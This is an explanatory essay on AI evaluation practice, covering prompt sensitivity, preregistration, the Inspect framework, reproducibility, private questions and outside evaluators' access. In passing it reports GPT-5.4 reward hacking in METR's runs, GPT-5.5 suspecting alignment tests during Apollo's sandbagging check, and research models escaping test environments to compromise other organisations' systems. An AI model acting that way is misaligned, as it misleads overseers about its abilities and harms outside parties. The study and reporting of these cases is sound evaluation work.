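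Small models can still be sensitive to prompt format. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the sentence that five small open models had to classify. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points on sentiment and news-topic tasks, but hardly changed on reasoning benchmarks. They also found that scores on ARC-Challenge fell from 71–90% to 10–20% when a prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, largely because their own scoring program looked for the answer letter in the wrong place.

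Software tools add another way for prompt wording to affect results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tested six open models under five wordings and measured how much the gap between two models changed with the wording. On graph problems, the median change fell from 25 points to 5 when they read the answer from a marked answer line instead of the first token, which supports Hua and colleagues. On questions about molecules and music, using the marked line made almost no difference.

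On the molecule questions, changing the prompt's wording typically moved the gap between two models by 17 points when the models could call a chemistry program, but by only 2 when the prompt already contained the program's report. The wording affected whether some models called the program. Qwen3-8B, asked to count the heavy atoms in one molecule, used the program under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. Letting models call the program through their built-in tool interface removed any detectable increase in sensitivity to wording on these questions, so an evaluator can sometimes fix the problem.

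Scoring thus explains much of the most dramatic figures, but not the whole effect. Nearly all of this evidence comes from capability tests. For safety tests, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls prompt sensitivity "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

### Testing many prompts

The usual remedy is to run several prompts and report the spread. Testing every format on every item would be expensive, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and tests the most likely candidates on more items. Testing 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

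The range of scores tends to widen as evaluators try more prompts, so it means little unless they also report how many they tried and how they chose them. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the number of variants and the rule for combining their scores. The right summary depends on the decision. An average over natural wordings suits questions about ordinary use, but the highest score matters more for misuse, because an attacker can pick the prompt.

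### One experiment, 2,430 versions

The prompt is only one of many choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how quickly they multiply, using an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a neutral estimate, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

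9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions

For each version she calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and typically 0.3 to 0.6 in people. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could truthfully report that three models from different companies all showed human-like anchoring, and leave out the versions in which they didn't.

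Some of this variation surely reflects real differences. The nine models may differ in how susceptible they are to anchoring, and a distant anchor may have a different effect from a near one, so the 2,430 versions do not all measure the same quantity. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The exercise shows how much freedom researchers have in their choices, but not how often they abuse it.

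Cost used to limit this kind of searching, because experiments on people require recruitment, payment and ethics review. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their items and scoring rules are mostly fixed. In behavioural experiments on AI agents, another version may cost cents and take seconds, and researchers can change nearly everything about the design. If there is no real effect and each version has a 5% chance of a false positive, a researcher who tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result.

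This can happen without dishonesty. Researchers naturally rework a prompt after a disappointing result and stop after a pleasing one. Readers see only the final version, and rerunning its code will probably reproduce the published result. Companies also have a commercial reason to choose tests that make their models look good. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) complain that some of the largest developers explain very little in recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) about why they included certain benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out.

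### Three proposals for preregistration

Medical researchers have long had to register clinical trials. Psychologists took up preregistration more widely as doubts about their field's published findings grew. In a large 2015 project, 36% of repeated psychology studies gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

Vaccaro's template adapts preregistration to AI agents. Before collecting data, researchers record the exact model version, every prompt word for word, the sampling settings and the limits on tokens and retries. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and how they will treat refusals. If a language model will score the answers, they specify its version and prompt too. They must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. If they plan to check the result on several models or prompts, they list them all in advance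 and report every result afterwards.

PREP-Eval covers AI evaluations of any kind and is aimed especially at small teams without an established procedure. Evaluators set the goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, in that order, then preregister before starting the remaining stages. The plan is "not carved in stone", and evaluators may return to an earlier stage when they discover a problem, but they have to document and justify each departure. Readers can then see whether the goals changed after the results came in.

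In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a form of preregistration for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify documents. It is meant to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one produces a significant result. Researchers would settle their procedure on existing models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the real analysis on the first qualifying model to come out. They couldn't tune their prompts on that model beforehand because it wouldn't exist yet.

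To test this, they gave 20 models two tasks with known answers, using 11 configurations that varied the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per request. Some of the prompts hinted at the desired answer. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model.

| Task (100 items each) | True value | Threshold for a false effect | False effects | Gone on the next model |
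|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether peer reviews from 2020 are AI-written | 0% | 3% | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Decide which of two days' food logs has fewer calories | Second day in 50% of pairs | 53% | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and preregistered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. This is a small test on a single new model. Even if the seven results were independent, the 95% interval for the share of configurations that stop producing the false effect would run from about 49% to 97%.

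The food-log figure of 72.7% is also hardly higher than guessing would produce. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so a false effect due to guessing would disappear on the next model about 69% of the time. A result needs 59 out of 100 to be statistically significant, and only two of the food-log results reached that. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose the lower threshold of 53 to make small shifts visible. But many of the false effects may have been luck, in which case a preregistered rerun with new food logs on the same model might also have removed them.

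For a researcher who registered on a random day in the study period, the median wait for the next model was only about ten days. In simulations with real effects added to the food-log data, switching to the next model did not detectably reduce statistical power. A researcher who strategically picked the most promising configuration still failed at least 60% of the time.

Safety evaluators usually have to judge a particular model, so they cannot wait for its successor, but they can commit to a plan before they get access to the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration roughly this way in its guidance glossary and calls it best practice. In its description, evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and draft reports before they start setting up the model for testing.

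### The case against

One objection is that preregistration is pointless when experiments are so cheap, because anyone who doubts a result can run the other versions. Vaccaro attributes this view to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy for researchers to try many versions without disclosing them, and that busy reviewers rarely do the checking. She is right about the incentives, but Horton is partly right about simple tests. If running all the reasonable versions costs a few dollars, publishing them all is more informative than committing to one. Researchers can also do both by preregistering the full set of versions and the rule for summarising them, which answers the complaint that any single registered version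 is arbitrary.

Preregistered plans can also be vague or fake. Vague plans are easier to spot, because readers can see that they leave the prompt or the scoring rule open. To fake a plan, a researcher could try many versions of an experiment and then register the one that worked best, and the experiments are so fast that nobody would notice the delay. Vaccaro's requirement to disclose pilot work makes lying about this riskier but doesn't prevent it. Registering a plan and then waiting to test it on an unreleased model does prevent it, but a researcher could still privately register many plans and publish only the one that worked. Some registries make that harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a set period.

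Preregistration might discourage exploration, which has led to some important findings about AI models. None of the three proposals forbids exploration. Vaccaro asks researchers to label unplanned findings as exploratory and to confirm them in a separate study. Preregistration does add planning time, and researchers may have to report an analysis they have come to think is second-best.

Models also change quickly. A company may withdraw the version named in a plan, or a new model may not follow the required answer format. Plans can include rules for such cases. Thomas and colleagues decided in advance to drop any model with more than 50% invalid answers, and Vaccaro's template allows conditional steps, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Researchers document changes they didn't anticipate as deviations from the plan.

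### Searching for a model's limit

The hardest case for preregistration is elicitation, because evaluators have to respond to what the model does and cannot write down the best prompt beforehand. But the search and the final measurement can use different items. The International Network suggests a three-way split as a starting point:

- 2 to 5 items to explore by hand and see how the model behaves
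- 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators do not look at until tuning is over

According to the Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning on the items used for the final score. An evaluator who tries 50 prompts on those items and reports the best result is partly reporting luck. Testing the chosen prompt on new items removes that luck and should preserve any real improvement.

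The split makes the final score less precise. In the imaginary 200-question evaluation, it would leave only 40 to 60 questions for that score. At 70% correct, the standard error would be about 6 to 7 points, compared with 3.2 for the full set. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more, so a large evaluation can reserve a bigger share for the final score.

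Held-out items give an unbiased score for the best setup the evaluator found, but they don't solve the problem Apollo Research raised, that testers may not have tried hard enough. Evaluators can at least preregister how much effort they will spend and when they will stop, so that readers can take this into account when interpreting a low score.

Two language model studies from 2026 show preregistration in practice, though neither is a safety evaluation. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compares human-written instructions with prompts found by automatic search. The researchers kept the test items sealed until the plan was final. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of every script, and the analysis stops if a file no longer matches its fingerprint. They acknowledge that they already knew the direction of the pattern from two earlier studies.

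*norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, also registered its second run after seeing the results of the first. It kept the original hypotheses and items but changed the design so that it could test those hypotheses, and it committed to a rule for choosing models before applying it. The researchers report that they discarded no runs. Access to the commercial models cost about $30, so in this case at least, preregistering required little beyond the work of planning.

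## Does open code let someone else reproduce the result?

Readers can learn from a preregistered plan what an evaluator meant to do, but a second team has to run the test to check the result. This was often hard in 2024. BetterBench, an assessment of AI benchmarks published that year, found that 17 of 24 lacked easy-to-run scripts for replicating their results. Anyone who wanted to check those results had to rebuild part of the test from its description, which could itself change the score.

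In May 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source, so anyone can read, run and change the code. Inspect is a framework of standard parts that evaluators use to build their own tests.

### One evaluation, part by part

The documentation for the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* uses a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can recognize that someone else holds a false belief. In one item, a sweater starts in a bucket, Noah leaves the patio, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model's task is to identify where Hannah will look for it.

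| Part | In the example | What it fixes or records |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Short stories, each with a question and a target answer ("pantry") | The items and the right answers |
| Solver | Ask for step-by-step reasoning, get an answer, then have the model criticise and revise it | Everything between the question and the final answer |
| Tools and sandbox | None needed (a hacking test might supply a command line on an isolated virtual computer) | What the model can do, and which files and programs it starts with |
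| Scorer | A language model compares the answer with the target | The marking rule |
| Epochs | One attempt per story, unless the evaluator asks for more | The number of attempts and the rule for combining them |
| Metrics | Accuracy and its standard error | The calculation that turns marks into reported figures |
| Log | A file for each run | Inputs, outputs, marks, model name and settings |

Because the parts are separate, a second team can change one and keep the rest. For example, it can run the same model on the same stories with a different scaffold, and attribute any change in score beyond what chance would explain to the scaffold.

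The example also shows that shared code can leave a setting unspecified. It doesn't name a judge, so Inspect uses the model under test as the judge. Two teams that run the same file on different models will therefore also use different judges, unless they explicitly choose the same one.

Epochs are repeated attempts at every item. With 100 items and five epochs, Inspect by default averages the five marks for each item before it computes the standard error, so it doesn't treat 500 attempts as 500 independent items. It can also compute Miller's clustered standard errors if the dataset labels the groups. But evaluators can combine attempts differently, such as by counting an item as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each item on each attempt, it scores about 10% with averaging and, with ten attempts, about 65% when any success counts. The higher figure may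 be more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, but readers can't interpret either figure without knowing which rule produced it.

The log lets others check a result without running the model again. According to the documentation index for the AI Security Institute's *Inspect AI*, evaluators can extract a run's items, messages and events as data tables and apply a new scorer to a finished run. If the original scorer had a bug, they can correct the scores even after the model's developer has withdrawn it.

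### Inspect Evals and the Engineering Playbook

Later in 2024 the institute launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that each organisation kept its own versions of benchmarks, which led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. The collection began with dozens of evaluations, including Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Agent benchmarks had been slow and complicated to set up, but users could now run those in the collection with a single command.

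By 2026 the collection had more than 200 evaluations, and the number of contributors to Inspect had grown from over 50 to over 240, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Under the collection's contributor guide, a new implementation should come with a report comparing its results with existing ones. This can catch large errors, but a match is weaker evidence that the implementation is correct when the comparison covers only a few items or models.

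According to the institute's own announcement, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, retired its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. The announcement also quotes a METR engineer who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also describes METR's move to Inspect from an earlier framework, Vivaria.

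The Engineering Playbook, which the institute released in mid-2026, covers the infrastructure around Inspect in five layers: Evaluate (Inspect itself), Isolate (containing untrusted code), Connect (managing and auditing calls to model providers), Run (the researchers' working platform) and Scale (hosting the largest open-weight models). The institute says that every team attempting serious evaluation had been building this infrastructure from scratch and rarely documenting it. A small university group may be able to run a multiple-choice test from Inspect Evals on a laptop, but rerunning a week of agent tests also requires the other layers.

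All this makes it easier to solve the problem that BetterBench found, at least for the benchmarks in the collection. But not everyone publishes their code. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, calls the situation "a mess" because many companies don't release enough information to show what they evaluated, and many academic projects don't release code or results.

### What a rerun needs besides code

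Two teams can run the same code and still test different things. In guidance completed in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the following records, among others.

| Record | Why the code alone is not enough |
|---|---|
| Model version | A company may change the model behind a product name |
| Provider and known serving details | Providers may shorten the text a model can take in, or store its weights less precisely |
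| Prompts, including the judge's | The wording can change both the answers and the marks |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts | More reasoning or more attempts usually raise the score |
| Whether safeguards were on | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Evaluation version and code commit (the identifier of one exact state of the code) | A bug fix can change the marks |
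| Full logs of the model and of any judge | An average conceals misread instructions, refusals and cheating |

The Network also wants each log labeled as coming from debugging, development or the final test. Readers with access to the logs could then see how many attempts came before the published one.

Inspect records many of these details automatically, but it cannot record what a provider doesn't disclose. The Network therefore recommends running a few exploratory items first and checking that the results roughly match the developer's published scores. This is a sensible way to catch a badly configured model, but it makes the evaluator's result less independent of the developer's, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores agree will rarely report a failure to reproduce.

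An agent's score can depend as much on its token budget and scaffold as on anything in the table. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own hacking tests when the scaffold condensed earlier work so that important details stayed available. A rerun with a smaller budget or a simpler scaffold could therefore produce a much lower score even if neither team made a mistake. OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising as performance under that budget, not as the model's limit.

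The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document on how to choose benchmarks for automated evaluations, run them and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March, and described consistent practices for reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". Six months later the Network was still citing the January draft. NIST has since turned to tests of uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI. In November it opened a draft on measuring uplift for comment until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

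Neither AI 800-2 nor the Network's guidance is mandatory. The Network's document also excludes agent evaluations, safeguard tests and uplift studies, which include many of the tests that matter most for safety, although it says that much of its advice applies to agents. After meeting in Seoul in July, members planned to focus particularly on agentic capabilities in their next guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

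### When the same code repeats the same mistake

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows why a reproducible result can still be wrong. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a given rate. GPT-5.4's results initially implied a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successful runs involved reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited a shortcut to get credit without doing the work as intended. When METR counted only successes without reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

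This was a re-scoring of existing runs, not a rerun. A second team using METR's original code and scorer would probably also have got a result near 13 hours, and the agreement would have looked reassuring. METR found the problem because people read its records of what the model did.

Logs can also give reasons to doubt a result that looks good. In a test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 had reason to think that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. It still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs. This makes the correct answers weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

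A shared framework can also spread mistakes. If a hundred teams use the same faulty scorer, they will all get the same wrong answer, whereas teams that had written their own scorers would probably disagree and look for the reason. The usual reply is that more people can find a mistake in public code, and that everyone benefits from the correction. This is persuasive for popular evaluations, but an obscure test may have hardly any readers. Version numbers also help readers tell which published results used a faulty version. Under the scheme the Network recommends, a change in the first number marks a significant change to the evaluation's design, and a change in the last marks a bug fix. For high-stakes results, it would be worth having a second team write the scorer afresh from the specification and run both scorers on the same logs.

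METR also re-evaluated models when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect and enlarged its set of tasks, so that it could compare the models under the new setup. OpenAI praises METR for reporting the change. Because the software and the tasks changed together, readers couldn't tell from a model's old and new estimates alone which change caused any difference between them.

### Leaked questions, dangerous questions and missing models

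Publishing the questions can damage the test. Companies may include them in training data, deliberately or not, and a later model may then score well from memory. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test.

The usual defence against models having seen the test questions is to keep some of them private. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests using the private questions as a control in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post in a series by members of the International Network. If a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably seen them or something like them. The number to keep private is still disputed. The institute argues for a large share, because developers can generate new training material from any public questions.

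There is also a statistical reason for this. Suppose the makers of the imaginary 200-question evaluation choose 40 questions at random to keep private, and a later model scores 85% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is from just below zero to 30 points, so even a gap this large could be due to chance. With 100 questions in each group, the same scores would give an interval of about 4 to 26 points.

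Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. The questions also don't stay entirely private if the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, a 2025 paper, argues that the debate over outside access has focused on protecting companies' models and often overlooked evaluators' privacy. Without that privacy, the paper argues, evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust.

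Two projects from 2026 try to keep test material from developers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is a voluntary programme that gives models blind data not intended for training, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). Google DeepMind has piloted what it calls the first double-blind AI evaluations, in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). These arrangements could protect both sides' secrets, but the public still could not check whether the questions were good.

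Some questions are too dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may need a detailed answer key, and a full report on a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) also gives attackers instructions. Here the Canadian institute recommends selective disclosure. The public would learn how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, and perhaps see invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more under suitable controls, and developers could get the details they need to fix a vulnerability. The institute still treats maximum transparency as the default, and wants confidence intervals in almost all reports. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, for example, it gives an interval of 74% to 89%.

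STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, is narrower. It sets out what developers should disclose about evaluations, initially chemical and biological ones, in the reports that accompany their models. The aim is to let outsiders judge whether a report has enough detail to assess a test's rigour. A developer can follow the standard without publishing hazardous questions. Readers of a good STREAM report could spot a weak baseline or a missing error bar, but they couldn't rerun the test.

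Open code isn't enough to reproduce a result when the model itself is unavailable. Companies withdraw old models, and some of the most important tests concern models they have never released. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

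### Letting outsiders in

If the public cannot rerun a test, a company can at least let an outside evaluator examine the evidence. OpenAI's guidance asks the resulting reports to state:

- whether the test compares models, estimates the most a model can do or probes its safeguards
- what the tasks involve
- which model, tools, scaffold and safeguards the evaluators used
- how much time, money and computation they allowed, and how many attempts
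- how they tried to bring out the model's abilities
- how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions and deliberate underperformance

The list makes an exception for security and confidentiality, so a company could still withhold the details a critic most needs. OpenAI says it gives evaluators reasoning traces when they need them, and that METR and Apollo Research have used this access since GPT-5.

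Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Readers can't judge that comparison without knowing which evaluations were used and how they worked.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Readers will get a valuable, informed second opinion, but they will have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see.

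The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the obvious objection. An evaluator working inside a company may still ask the wrong questions or be unable to publish the answers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to prevent this by asking that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the nature of their access, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

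Independence is harder to secure than access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's separate standard for third-party evaluations because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they won't be invited back if they write a harsh report, and that pressure will exist under almost any rules as long as companies choose who gets access.

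The Forum's letter also asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. If at least two of them examined the same question, this would be the closest thing to replication for evidence that has to stay secret. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.
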